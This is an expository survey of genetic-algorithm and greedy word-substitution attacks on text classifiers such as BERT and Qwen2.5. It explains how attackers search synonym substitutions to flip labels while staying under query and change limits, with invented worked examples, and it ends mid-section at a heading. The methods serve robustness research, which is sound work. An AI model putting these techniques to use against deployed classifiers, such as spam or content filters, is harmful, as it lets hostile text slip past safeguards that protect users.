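# Genetic algorithms for multi-objective adversarial attacks on text classifiers, from Alzantot et al. (2018) onward

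## What a word-substitution attack must achieve, and how a genetic algorithm searches

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an e-mail. Most text classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Large language models can classify text without such training. As *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes, the model receives an instruction with the text and answers in ordinary words, and this answer is then converted to a label.

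An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its meaning to a human is unchanged. Researchers build such texts to test how robust a classifier, called the victim model, is. Some attacks misspell words and others paraphrase whole sentences. Word substitution replaces single words with listed candidates, usually synonyms. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, explain that word substitution has drawn the most research because misspellings often break the grammar and are easy to defend against, while paraphrases tend to stray from the original.

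A word substitution must preserve the text's meaning because otherwise the correct answer may change along with the prediction. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that identifies gender. Changing "she" to "he" flips the prediction, but it also changes the correct answer, so the classifier has made no mistake and the attack is invalid.

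### What the attacker can see

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) sorts attacks into three settings by how much access the attacker has to the victim model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a score-based (soft-label) attack, the attacker sees only the class probabilities. In a label-only (hard-label or decision-based) attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label.

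A score-based attacker gets much more information from each query than a label-only attacker. Suppose a swap lowers the probability of the correct label from 78% to 71%. The score-based attacker can see that the swap helped, but the label-only attacker sees no change until the label flips. Both use one query for each text they send to the victim model.

A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. The two goals are identical when there are only two labels.

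### Candidate sets and the size of the search

For each word in the text, the attacker needs a candidate set, which is a list of allowed replacements. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sources. A thesaurus such as WordNet gives real synonyms but has gaps, and often misses the sense in which the text uses a word. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, supply any number of neighbours, but these can include opposites such as "fast" and "slow", which are close together because they occur in similar contexts. Counter-fitting moves such pairs apart. A language model can also supply words for a blanked-out position, which fit the context better, but this takes more computation.

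The source of substitutes affects the rest of the attack because it determines how many candidates the search can try. Zang and colleagues found an average of three to four substitutes per word using either WordNet or embeddings filtered by a language model. They found eleven to fourteen using HowNet, a dictionary that tags words with elementary units of meaning. WordNet had no synonym for "pie".

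Once the candidate sets exist, the attack is a combinatorial problem in which each word is either kept or replaced with one of its candidates. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text with W words and T candidates for each. For 20 words and 8 candidates, that is 9^20 − 1, or about 1.2 × 10^19. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 385,000 years. Liu and colleagues show that the problem belongs to a family that is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to find the best combination.

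That number overstates how hard it is to search the versions of a short text, though. If the attacker may change at most 10% of the words, a 20-word text allows two changes, which leaves only 12,320 versions. Under the same cap, a 200-word review allows twenty changes and has more than 10^45 versions. A clever search is therefore much easier to justify for long texts than for short ones.

### Aims that pull against each other

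An attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label, while changing few words, keeping the meaning close and the grammar sound, and making few queries. These aims conflict. Zang and colleagues took an existing genetic attack and loosened its limits on how similar a substitute word had to be. Against BERT, a widely used language model, on short film-review sentences, the attack's success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes in which human readers still saw the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two gives the rate of genuine successes, which fell from about 49% to about 47%. Against an older type of network, the same loosening raised genuine successes from roughly 44% to 54%.

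How an attack handles the conflict depends on which part of the attack encodes each aim. The library *TextAttack* (2020) builds every attack from four parts: a goal function that checks whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation that generates changes, constraints that rule changes out, and a search method that selects what to try next. An aim can be set as a constraint with a pass-or-fail limit. For example, *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) requires a wrong label, at most 10% of words changed, a similarity score of at least 0.9 and at most 1,000 queries. Under such limits, changing one word in a 20-word text counts as no better than changing two.

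The attacker can instead minimise a weighted sum of the aims. TextHoaxer, a label-only attack that *TrustGLM* (2025) summarises, does this with terms for similarity, the size of the changes and the number of changes. HLBB, another label-only attack in the same summary, maximises similarity and treats the wrong label as a constraint.

The remaining option is to keep each aim as a separate objective. As Emmerich and Deutz (2018) explain in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, the search then returns a set of trade-offs to choose from afterwards, whereas using weights requires someone to state preferences before the search.

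### Dominance and the Pareto front

Without weights, the search needs another way to compare candidates. Emmerich and Deutz define it for objectives that are all to be minimised: one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates. (Strictly, the front consists of their objective values, but the looser usage is common.)

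Suppose an attack produces three rewrites of a positive review, and the objectives are to minimize the number of changed words and the probability that the victim still gives to "positive". Rewrite A changes one word and leaves 60%, B changes three and leaves 45%, and C changes four and leaves 48%. B dominates C because it changes fewer words and lowers the probability further. A and B do not dominate each other, so they form the front. With two labels, B and C both fool the classifier because they leave "positive" below 50%, but A does not. A text can therefore be on the front without being a successful attack. Even the untouched original would be on the front if it were included in the comparison, because every rewrite changes at least one word.

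If C is replaced with a rewrite D that changes four words and leaves a probability of 20%, then A, B and D are all on the front, and B is the successful attack with the fewest changes. But a weighted sum can never select B. If the sum adds w for each changed word to the remaining probability, B beats A only when w is below 0.075 and beats D only when w is above 0.25. A constraint of "at most three words" would find B at once, but only if somebody knew to set the limit at three.

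### How a genetic algorithm searches

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it over repeated rounds, called generations. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) store each candidate as a list of changes to the original text. In their example, the original is "green grapes are very tasty", and the list "grapes → apples, very → highly" stands for "green apples are highly tasty".

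Suppose a victim model labels the original text positive, and the population has three members. The algorithm compares the members by their fitness, which here is the probability the model assigns to "negative". The fitness values are invented.

| Member | Changes | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| green apples are highly tasty | grapes → apples, very → highly | 0.10 | 1/6 |
| green grapes are rather tasty | very → rather | 0.20 | 1/3 |
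| green grapes are very palatable | tasty → palatable | 0.30 | 1/2 |

Selection draws parents at random, with chances in proportion to fitness, so the weakest member can still become a parent. Crossover then builds a child from two parents. In the uniform version that Singh and colleagues use, each parent's change has a 50% chance of passing to the child. If the parents are the last two members in the table, the child inherits both changes a quarter of the time, giving "green grapes are rather palatable". Another quarter of the time it inherits neither, which gives back the original sentence.

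In Singh and colleagues' design, mutation picks a random word, excluding stop words such as "the", and either replaces it or, if it has already been replaced, updates the replacement. This might turn the child into "greenish grapes are rather palatable" and possibly flip the label. Only crossover can restore an original word.

That sentence is lukewarm at best, so a human might no longer call it positive. The fitness in the table measures only the label, so it doesn't penalize this drift or the change from "grapes" to "apples". The attack has to preserve meaning through the candidate sets, the constraints or the fitness itself.

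Crossover and mutation are random, so they can destroy the best text found so far. Elitism prevents this by copying the best member unchanged into the next generation. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) use elitism in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the first genetic attack on text classifiers. When there are several objectives, fitness becomes a vector and selection can be based on dominance. NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that does this, ranks solutions first by dominance and then by how few other solutions are close to them. Mathai and colleagues (2020) apply it to text in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*.

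Any such search has to divide its queries between exploration (trying untested changes) and exploitation (building on the changes that have scored best so far). Mutation mostly explores, while selection mostly exploits. Too little exploration fills the population with near-copies, and crossing two identical parents produces nothing new, while too much makes the search barely better than guessing. The balance can shift during a run. Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a relative of the genetic algorithm in which candidates move towards good texts already found. The probability that a candidate moves towards the best text the swarm has found rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over the run, so the candidates spread out early and gather late.

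### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of texts that the victim model misclassifies after the attack, counting only those it classified correctly before. Some papers instead report accuracy under attack, which is the original accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. For example, if the original accuracy is 80% and the success rate is 75%, the accuracy under attack is 20%.

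The modification rate is the percentage of words changed, and papers commonly average it over successful attacks only. Chen and colleagues found that weakened versions of their method often changed fewer words per successful attack, because they tended to succeed only on easy texts. A low modification rate therefore doesn't show that an attack is subtle if its success rate is also low.

Most studies measure how well the altered text preserves meaning with sentence-embedding similarity. A model such as the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the original and altered texts into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Roth and colleagues warn that automatic scores of this kind are not yet close to human judgement.

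Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. It measures how badly a language model, often GPT-2, predicts each word from the words before it, and is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 100 words. Scores depend heavily on the dataset. In the experiments of Zang and colleagues, adversarial texts scored between 89 and 124 on long reviews and between 277 and 320 on short ones, so comparisons across datasets are not very informative. Yoo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting the percentage change from the original text. Some studies also count grammar errors with a grammar checker.

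Human validity is the share of successful attacks in which people still give the altered text its original label. It is expensive to measure, but it is the only one of these measures that directly tests whether a text meets the definition of an adversarial example. Zang and colleagues paid annotators to label 200 adversarial texts and found validity between 65.5% and 74.5% for the three attacks they compared. The annotators agreed with the official label on 90% of the unaltered texts, so 90% is the realistic ceiling, but even against that ceiling a good part of the reported successes are in doubt.

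The same few datasets recur from paper to paper. The lengths below come from Zang and colleagues for IMDB, SST-2 and SNLI, and from Singh and colleagues for MR and AG News.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment of full film reviews | 2 | 234 |
| MR | sentiment of short film-review excerpts | 2 | 20 |
| SST-2 | sentiment of single review sentences | 2 | 17 |
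| AG News | topic of news items | 4 | 43 |
| SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 8 |

In SNLI the attacker usually changes only the second sentence, the hypothesis. A cap of 25% on eight words allows two substitutions.

The models usually attacked are WordCNN, a convolutional network that detects patterns in short runs of words; WordLSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in order and retains information from earlier words; and BERT, which is pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text before being trained on the task. Newer studies also attack large language models. For example, Chen and colleagues attack Qwen2.5 both with and without fine-tuning.

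## Why gradient and deletion scores mislead a search with several aims

Most attacks decide which words to change first without using a population. They score each word of the original text, then replace words from the highest score down until the label flips. The scores come either from the victim model's gradients or from deleting words and measuring how the model's confidence changes. Both kinds of score suit an attacker who mainly wants a wrong label. An attacker who also wants to make few changes and stay close to the original meaning runs into several problems, some of which affect only one kind of score.

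### Gradient scoring

A neural classifier represents each word as a vector, called an embedding. The classifier's loss, J, is high when the correct label gets a low probability. The gradient of J with respect to a word's embedding, written g here, points in the direction in which a small change to the embedding would raise the loss fastest.

Many attacks rank words by the length (norm) of this gradient, ‖g‖. As Roth and colleagues point out, length without direction cannot predict precisely what a replacement will do. A more informative score takes the replacement into account. Swapping word a for word b moves the embedding from e_a to e_b, so a first-order estimate of the change in loss is

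(e_b − e_a) · g

Suppose g is (2, −1). By this estimate, a synonym that moves the embedding by (0.3, 0.1) raises the loss by 0.5, while one that moves it by (−0.3, 0.1) lowers the loss by 0.7. The norm of g is 2.24 in both cases, because g is computed at the original word and doesn't depend on the synonym.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) uses this estimate to attack a classifier that reads text character by character. One forward and one backward run of the classifier give estimates for every possible swap, whereas exact figures would take a separate run for each. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each change and uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at once. On AG News it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the wrong label had to reach a confidence of 0.9.

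### Deletion scoring

An attacker without the weights can measure a word's importance with queries instead. The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?* If p(x) is the probability that the victim gives to the correct label of text x, TextFooler scores word i as

p(x) − p(x without word i)

If removing the word flips the label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability.

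TextFooler then goes down the ranking, skipping stop words. For each word, it collects up to 50 synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and discards any that have a different part of speech or push sentence similarity below a threshold. If any remaining synonym flips the label, the attack picks the one with the highest similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

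Ranking n words takes n queries, a small part of the total. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries against BERT for the short MR texts and 1,134 for the much longer IMDB reviews.

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) adds a test of the synonyms to the ranking itself. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, define a word's saliency as the fall in p when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. They also try every synonym of every word on the original text and note the largest fall each word can produce. The ranking score is

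softmax(saliency) × largest fall from a synonym

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, which shrinks the relative differences between them. A word with a saliency of 0.30 gets only 1.28 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0.05, because e^0.25 is 1.28. If the first word's best synonym lowers p by 0.05 and the second word's by 0.10, the second word ranks higher. So despite its name, PWWS ranks words largely by how much their best synonyms lower p.

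For 20 words with 8 candidates each, deletion ranking takes 20 queries and PWWS takes 180, not counting the query for the original text. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) attributes the high query count to the ranking step, which must cover every synonym of every word, while the replacement step stops after a few words. Its attack therefore saves queries only in the ranking step.

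### One number for several aims

All of these scores estimate only the effect on the victim's confidence in the correct label. TextFooler checks similarity, but only after it has ranked the words to replace. A word with a large effect on that confidence therefore goes to the top of the ranking even if all its synonyms distort the sentence. This is likely to happen often in sentiment classification, because the words that affect the classifier's output tend to be the ones that express the opinion.

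*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) describes attacks that try to change the explanation of a prediction but not the predicted label. Earlier versions of these attacks still used deletion scores, ordering words by their effect on the class probability. That effect is at best an indirect guide to the explanation.

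In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) ran the greedy algorithm of PWWS against BERT on four IMDB reviews. They plotted the attack objective, 1 − p, against the two neglected aims, the number of substituted words and similarity to the original. As the objective grew, the number of substitutions rose rapidly and similarity fell quickly on all four reviews.

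The number of substitutions rises partly because PWWS never restores a word. Four texts are also a very small sample. The fall in similarity is more informative. Neither the ranking nor the choice of synonym depends on similarity, so nothing in the algorithm slows the fall.

Computing a separate gradient for each aim fails for the number of changed words and for the label flip, because both are step functions. The number of changed words jumps from 3 to 4 with nothing in between, and the label stays the same until the probability crosses a boundary. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it doesn't show which way to move. Gradient attacks use the loss as a smooth substitute for the label flip, but the word count has no comparable substitute. Deletion scoring needs no slope, but it can't use the word count to rank words either, because each replacement adds exactly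 one to the count.

A sentence encoder is itself a neural network, so an attacker could compute the gradient of similarity through it, or could simply measure how much each swap lowers similarity.

### From a word to its synonym

The gradient describes what happens very close to the current embedding, but a substitution replaces that embedding with another word's. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu et al., 2018) says the gradient estimates the effect of this change poorly because the embeddings of synonyms may not be close together and common network components aren't smooth. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged. At an input of −0.1 its slope is zero, so the linear estimate predicts no effect through that unit, even for a synonym that raises the input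 to 0.5 and the output from 0 to 0.5.

Ren and colleagues compared two attacks that use WordNet synonyms. One picks synonyms by the linear estimate, and the other goes through the text in reading order and tests each synonym on the victim model. On IMDB, the linear estimate reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 37.43%, while testing in reading order reduced it to 10.00%. On AG News, the linear estimate was less effective than picking synonyms at random, leaving a character-level network with 72.14% accuracy compared with 67.80%.

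Lei and colleagues separated the choice of position from the choice of replacement. The table gives success rates against a convolutional network when the attack may change up to 20% of the words.

| How the attack chooses | Yelp reviews | Spam filtering |
|---|---|---|
| linear estimate picks the replacement | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| tests replacements on the victim, one word at a time | 45.0% | 24.9% |
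| gradient norm picks five positions, then tests combinations of replacements | 55.9% | 45.3% |

The gradient is evidently decent for choosing where to make a change but bad for choosing what to put there. The victim model in this experiment kept dropout, a source of random noise, on during the attack, which Lei and colleagues say made the effect of a single swap hard to distinguish from chance. This noise may explain part of the gap between the last two rows, but it hardly explains the first row, especially as Ren and colleagues found a similar weakness.

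HotFlip's word-level results add only weak evidence. The method produced just 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, from 2% of the correctly classified test sentences in a film-review dataset. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. These rules left so few candidates that any search might have failed.

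Deletion scoring doesn't rely on a linear estimate, but it measures the effect of removing a word, whereas the attacker will replace it. Removal and replacement can have opposite effects. In one of HotFlip's successful attacks, changing "good" to "terrific" was enough to flip the label of a very negative review. Removing "good" would probably make the classifier more certain that the review is negative, so the word's deletion score would be below zero, near the bottom of the ranking. HotFlip's directional estimate can find such a swap, but the gradient norm, like deletion scoring, contains no information about the candidate replacements.

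Ren and colleagues' results suggest that this weakness is common. They compared replacing words in order of saliency with replacing them in reading order on six combinations of dataset and model, using the same rule for picking synonyms. Saliency order lowered accuracy more in three combinations, less in two and equally in one. PWWS, which combines saliency with the measured effect of each synonym, lowered accuracy the most and changed the fewest words in all six. On IMDB with the convolutional network, it replaced 3.81% of the words, against 14.38% for saliency order and 15.06% for reading order.

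An attack can also learn which words matter from its own earlier queries. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) starts with deletion scores, then fits a logistic regression to the queries that have succeeded or failed so far. A word's importance becomes its estimated contribution to a successful attack rather than to the prediction.

### Words that work together

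PWWS still tests each synonym alone, with every other word unchanged. TextFooler's deletion scores and a gradient computed once have the same limitation, which matters whenever the effect of one substitution depends on another.

In an invented example, the victim model gives a text's correct label a probability of 0.80, and the predicted label flips if that probability falls below 0.50. Three words, A, B and C, have one synonym each, and deletion scoring ranks them in that order. Replacing A lowers the probability by 0.10, whether or not B and C are replaced. Replacing only B or only C lowers it by 0.05, but replacing both lowers it by 0.32. Replacing A lowers the text's similarity to the original by 0.12, while replacing B and C lowers it by 0.02 each.

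| Words replaced | Probability of correct label | Similarity | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 1.00 | no |
| A | 0.70 | 0.88 | no |
| B | 0.75 | 0.98 | no |
| C | 0.75 | 0.98 | no |
| A, B | 0.65 | 0.86 | no |
| A, C | 0.65 | 0.86 | no |
| B, C | 0.48 | 0.96 | yes |
| A, B, C | 0.38 | 0.84 | yes |

A greedy attack replaces A, then B, then C, and the label flips only at the third change. The resulting text has three substitutions and a similarity of 0.84. Replacing only B and C also flips the label, with two substitutions and a similarity of 0.96. If the attacker's objectives are a wrong label, few changes and high similarity, {B, C} dominates {A, B, C}. The greedy attack never tries {B, C} because it replaces A first and doesn't undo that change.

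Testing all remaining swaps again after each change doesn't help here. A still gives the largest single fall, so it still goes first.

The standard defence of greedy search is that it does well when returns diminish (submodularity), meaning that a substitution never helps more after other substitutions than it would have helped before them. Lei and colleagues explain that, under this condition, a greedy search that tests the available changes at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for a given number of changes. In the example, the condition fails because C lowers the probability by 0.05 on the original text but by 0.27 once B is in place. Greedy search then falls below the guaranteed 63%, since its two changes lower the probability by 0.15, which is 47% of the 0.32 that B and C achieve together.

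Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns for two simplified kinds of network. One is a convolutional network whose windows don't overlap and whose output weights are never negative, and the proof considers only substitutions that raise its internal signals. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. Practical classifiers don't meet these conditions, but Yoo and colleagues read their results as a sign that attacks on transformers, the family that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular. Pairs like B and C are possible, but none of these studies counted how often they occur. Even if the attack objective were perfectly submodular, the 63% guarantee would apply only to that objective and not to similarity.

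Even with better scores, a single greedy run stops at the first flip it reaches and returns only one text. Suppose the attacker also wants the classifier to be confident in its mistake, perhaps because the altered text has to fool other classifiers too. Then {A, B, C} has an advantage, with 0.38 against 0.48, so neither text dominates the other, and both are on the Pareto front. The greedy run returns one of them, and the attacker doesn't learn that the other exists.

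### Scores that are missing or falsified

An attacker who sees only labels can't compute either score in its usual form. Gradients require the model's weights, and Alzantot and colleagues count not needing gradients as an added benefit of their genetic algorithm. Deletion scores require probabilities. The attacker can still delete a word and see whether the label changes, but in a long review one deletion rarely changes it, so nearly all words score zero. Testing synonyms has the same problem because, as Liu and colleagues note, all failed attempts look alike, however close they came to changing the label.

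Even an attacker with access to the weights can get misleading gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small second network to have large gradients on chosen words but almost no influence on the prediction, and merged it into a BERT classifier. On sentiment analysis, the merged model made the same predictions as the original 99% of the time. In a version built to highlight the first word, that word had the highest gradient score in 99.5% of sentences, compared with 8.3% in the original model. In another version, built to highlight stop words, HotFlip wasted changes on words like "a" and "of". A model's gradients can therefore be almost unrelated to what determines its predictions. The model's owner has to cause this deliberately, so it is a possible defence or deception rather than an everyday fault of gradients.

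### What the rankings still do well

Deletion ranking can still make an effective attack. TextFooler, which uses it, cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB. Yoo and colleagues compared several orders for replacing words, using the same candidate sets and constraints and no limit on queries. These are their results for BERT on Yelp business reviews, with HowNet substitutes. The modification rates cover only texts that every search method attacked successfully.

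| Order of replacement | Success rate | Average queries | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 72.3% | 279 | 7.46% |
| gradient norm | 77.6% | 189 | 5.58% |
| deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.10% |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.11% |
| greedy, testing all swaps again after each change | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.52% |

Deletion ranking uses a tenth of the queries of the full greedy search and succeeds almost as often, but it changes twice as many words. Yoo and colleagues found the same doubling with the other two sources of substitutes they tried.

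With WordNet substitutes, Yoo and colleagues found that deletion order barely beat random order on success, at 54.3% against 53.9%, when every version could continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. Ranking made a much larger difference for Jin and colleagues because they limited the number of changes. When they replaced TextFooler's ranking with random choice and allowed only as many changes as the ranked version had used, BERT's accuracy on MR under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Much of the ranking's benefit is therefore that it reduces the number of changes needed, which is one of the attacker's aims even though the score doesn't measure it.

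An attacker could also easily repair the greedy search in the invented example. Dividing each synonym's fall in probability by its loss of similarity gives 0.83 for A and 2.5 for B and C, so a search in that order finds {B, C} directly. A beam search that keeps two texts per round would also find it, because one of the two would contain B or C. A final pass that tries to restore each changed word would find it too, using at most three extra queries. But using the ratio means accepting a fixed exchange rate between confidence and similarity, and the final pass can only remove changes from the one text the search has already reached.

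Genetic attacks search differently. Singh and colleagues, for instance, pick the words to change at random to avoid local optima like the one that traps the greedy search here. Random choice alone is unlikely to find B and C together, because a 20-word text has 190 pairs of words and only one is the right pair. But a population can find B and C in separate members and then combine them. If fitness is the probability of the wrong label, members that contain only A, only B and only C have fitness 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25. Selection in proportion to fitness only slightly favours A, so B and C have a good chance of surviving in separate members, and uniform crossover between those two members produces a child with both changes a quarter of the time.

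## The first genetic attack on text classifiers: Alzantot et al., 2018

Alzantot and colleagues presented their attack in Brussels in 2018 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The attack is score-based and targeted, so on SNLI it has to change the classifier's prediction from "entailment" to "contradiction" or the reverse. A change to "neutral" doesn't count as a success.

### Why the attack avoids gradients

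Most attacks on image classifiers at the time used gradients to shift many pixels by tiny amounts. Alzantot and colleagues argue that this doesn't carry over to text, because readers can see every changed word, while tiny pixel changes go unnoticed. Words are also discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. An attacker can use gradients with respect to the word embeddings instead, but shifting every embedding this way amounts to replacing every word with a nearby one, without checking grammar.

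Most of this is an argument against moving a whole sentence through embedding space. It is less convincing against HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose one swap at a time and which Alzantot and colleagues list as parallel work. Only the attacker's lack of access to the model's weights rules out HotFlip. The better reason to distrust gradients for choosing replacements is that their linear estimate performed badly when Ren and colleagues and Lei and colleagues tested it.

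### Perturb, the routine that changes one word

A routine called Perturb introduces every new substitution in the attack. It takes a text, which may already contain substitutions, and changes one word in four steps:

1. It draws a word at random, with a probability proportional to the number of neighbours the word has within a distance of 0.5 in an embedding space. Common articles and prepositions are exempt.
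2. It takes the word's N = 8 nearest neighbours and discards any that are farther away than 0.5.
3. It ranks the rest by how well they fit the surrounding words according to a language model, and keeps the best K = 4.
4. It tries each of these in the text, queries the victim model, and inserts the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

Suppose a text has four words that Perturb can change: "dull" with eight neighbours, "weak" with six, "film" with four and "plot" with two. Perturb then draws "dull" 40% of the time and "plot" 10% of the time. These probabilities are proportional to the number of neighbours and don't depend on how much a word matters to the classifier. Alzantot and colleagues weight the draw this way so that the search has enough replacements to choose from.

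Many words can never be drawn for replacement, because the 2018 design gives a weight of zero to any word without neighbours. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that 24,389 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 had no neighbours.

Random drawing still covers a text fairly well because the attack calls Perturb 60 times to build its first population. If a review has 60 changeable words with equal weights, the chance that at least one call draws a particular word is 1 − (59/60)^60, or about 63%. Scoring the first population gives a rough idea of which substitutions help and, unlike deletion scoring, tests actual replacements.

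### Where the neighbours come from

The neighbours come from GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, after counter-fitting, which moves opposites apart. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, achieved this by adjusting the vectors to minimise a sum of three kinds of penalty. With d for the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ for the distance after it (both are 1 minus the cosine), the penalties are:

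- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d′), which pushes the words apart until their vectors are at right angles
- for each pair of synonyms, d′, which pulls the words together
- for each pair of words that started close together, max(0, d′ − d), which discourages them from moving apart

The third penalty preserves what the original vectors had learned from large amounts of text. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop.

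Before counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The correlation between the GloVe similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58, still well below the average of 0.78 for individual human raters.

"Afford" is also a verb, so it cannot replace "expensive" in a normal sentence. The language model is meant to filter out such candidates, but it is only used to rank them, without requiring a minimum score. If a word has four neighbours or fewer, all of them survive this step.

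Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News. On average, the 30 included 0.22 synonyms in the sense used in the text, 1.01 synonyms in some other sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. These figures probably make the 2018 attack look worse than it is, because its eight nearest neighbours should be better than the nearest 30 and Chiang and Lee counted only synonyms listed in WordNet, which has gaps.

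But a stricter distance limit wouldn't solve the problem. Chiang and Lee tested how well embedding similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms, so counter-fitting works as intended, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. A stricter limit would therefore tend to keep "recommends" and reject "commend" as replacements for "recommend".

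### The outer loop

The genetic algorithm around Perturb has a population of 60 texts and runs for at most 20 generations. Alzantot and colleagues build the first population by applying Perturb to the original text 60 times. Each generation then proceeds as follows:

1. The attack queries the victim model for the fitness of every member, which is the probability of the target label.
2. If the fittest member already has the target label, the attack returns it and stops.
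3. Otherwise it copies the fittest member unchanged into the next generation.
4. It fills the other 59 places with children. For each child it draws two parents, with chances proportional to fitness, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability. It then applies Perturb to the child.

Exploration comes from Perturb's random choice of position and from crossover, which produces combinations that no member has tried. Exploitation comes from Perturb's insertion of the best of the four replacements, from copying the fittest member and from favouring fitter parents. Because Perturb measures each replacement in the member's current text, it can detect when an earlier substitution has made another one useful, as with words B and C in the earlier example.

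When the victim model is confident, selection in proportion to fitness is very sensitive to small differences between members. If one member gives the target label a probability of 0.010 and another gives it 0.001, the first is ten times as likely to become a parent, although both are far from success. The re-implementation in TextAttack's *Genetic Algorithm Word Swap* instead uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.3, which would make the first member only about 1.03 times as likely, so its choice of parents at that stage is almost random. Results from TextAttack's version therefore do not exactly represent the 2018 attack.

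### One generation by hand

Suppose the text is "a dull film with a weak plot", the target label is "positive", and the population has three members instead of 60. The victim model initially gives "positive" a probability of 0.10. The numbers and candidate words in this example are invented.

The first call to Perturb draws "dull". The language model keeps "boring", "dreary", "bland" and "drab" as replacements. These give the "positive" class probabilities of 0.08, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively, so Perturb inserts "drab". Two more calls complete the population.

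| Member | Text | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a drab film with a weak plot | 0.20 | 29% |
| 2 | a dull film with a fragile plot | 0.35 | 50% |
| 3 | a dull picture with a weak plot | 0.15 | 21% |

No member has the target label yet, so the attack copies member 2 and builds two children.

For the first child, the algorithm draws members 1 and 2 as parents. They differ in two places, and the child gets "drab" from one and "fragile" from the other, which has a one-in-four chance. Perturb then draws "film" and replaces it with "picture". The result is "a drab picture with a fragile plot", with a probability of 0.53.

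For the second child, the algorithm draws member 2 as both parents, which the pseudocode allows, so crossover changes nothing. Perturb then selects "fragile" and replaces it with "delicate", giving "a dull film with a delicate plot" and a probability of 0.41.

In the next round, the attack finds that the classifier gives the first child the target label, so it returns that child. But three of the child's seven words are new, so the attack counts as a failure under the 20% cap that Alzantot and colleagues used for reviews.

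In the second child, "weak" became "fragile" and then "delicate", but a delicate plot could be a good thing. Each step was short, but Perturb measures distance from the current word, not the original. Jia and colleagues call this semantic drift. They followed all such links through the vocabulary and found that 19,122 words were connected, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A run of 20 generations is unlikely to get from "good" to "bad", because Perturb would have to draw the same position many times, but two or three steps are plausible. TextAttack prevents this drift by forbidding a second change to the same word.

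### One number for fitness, filters for the rest

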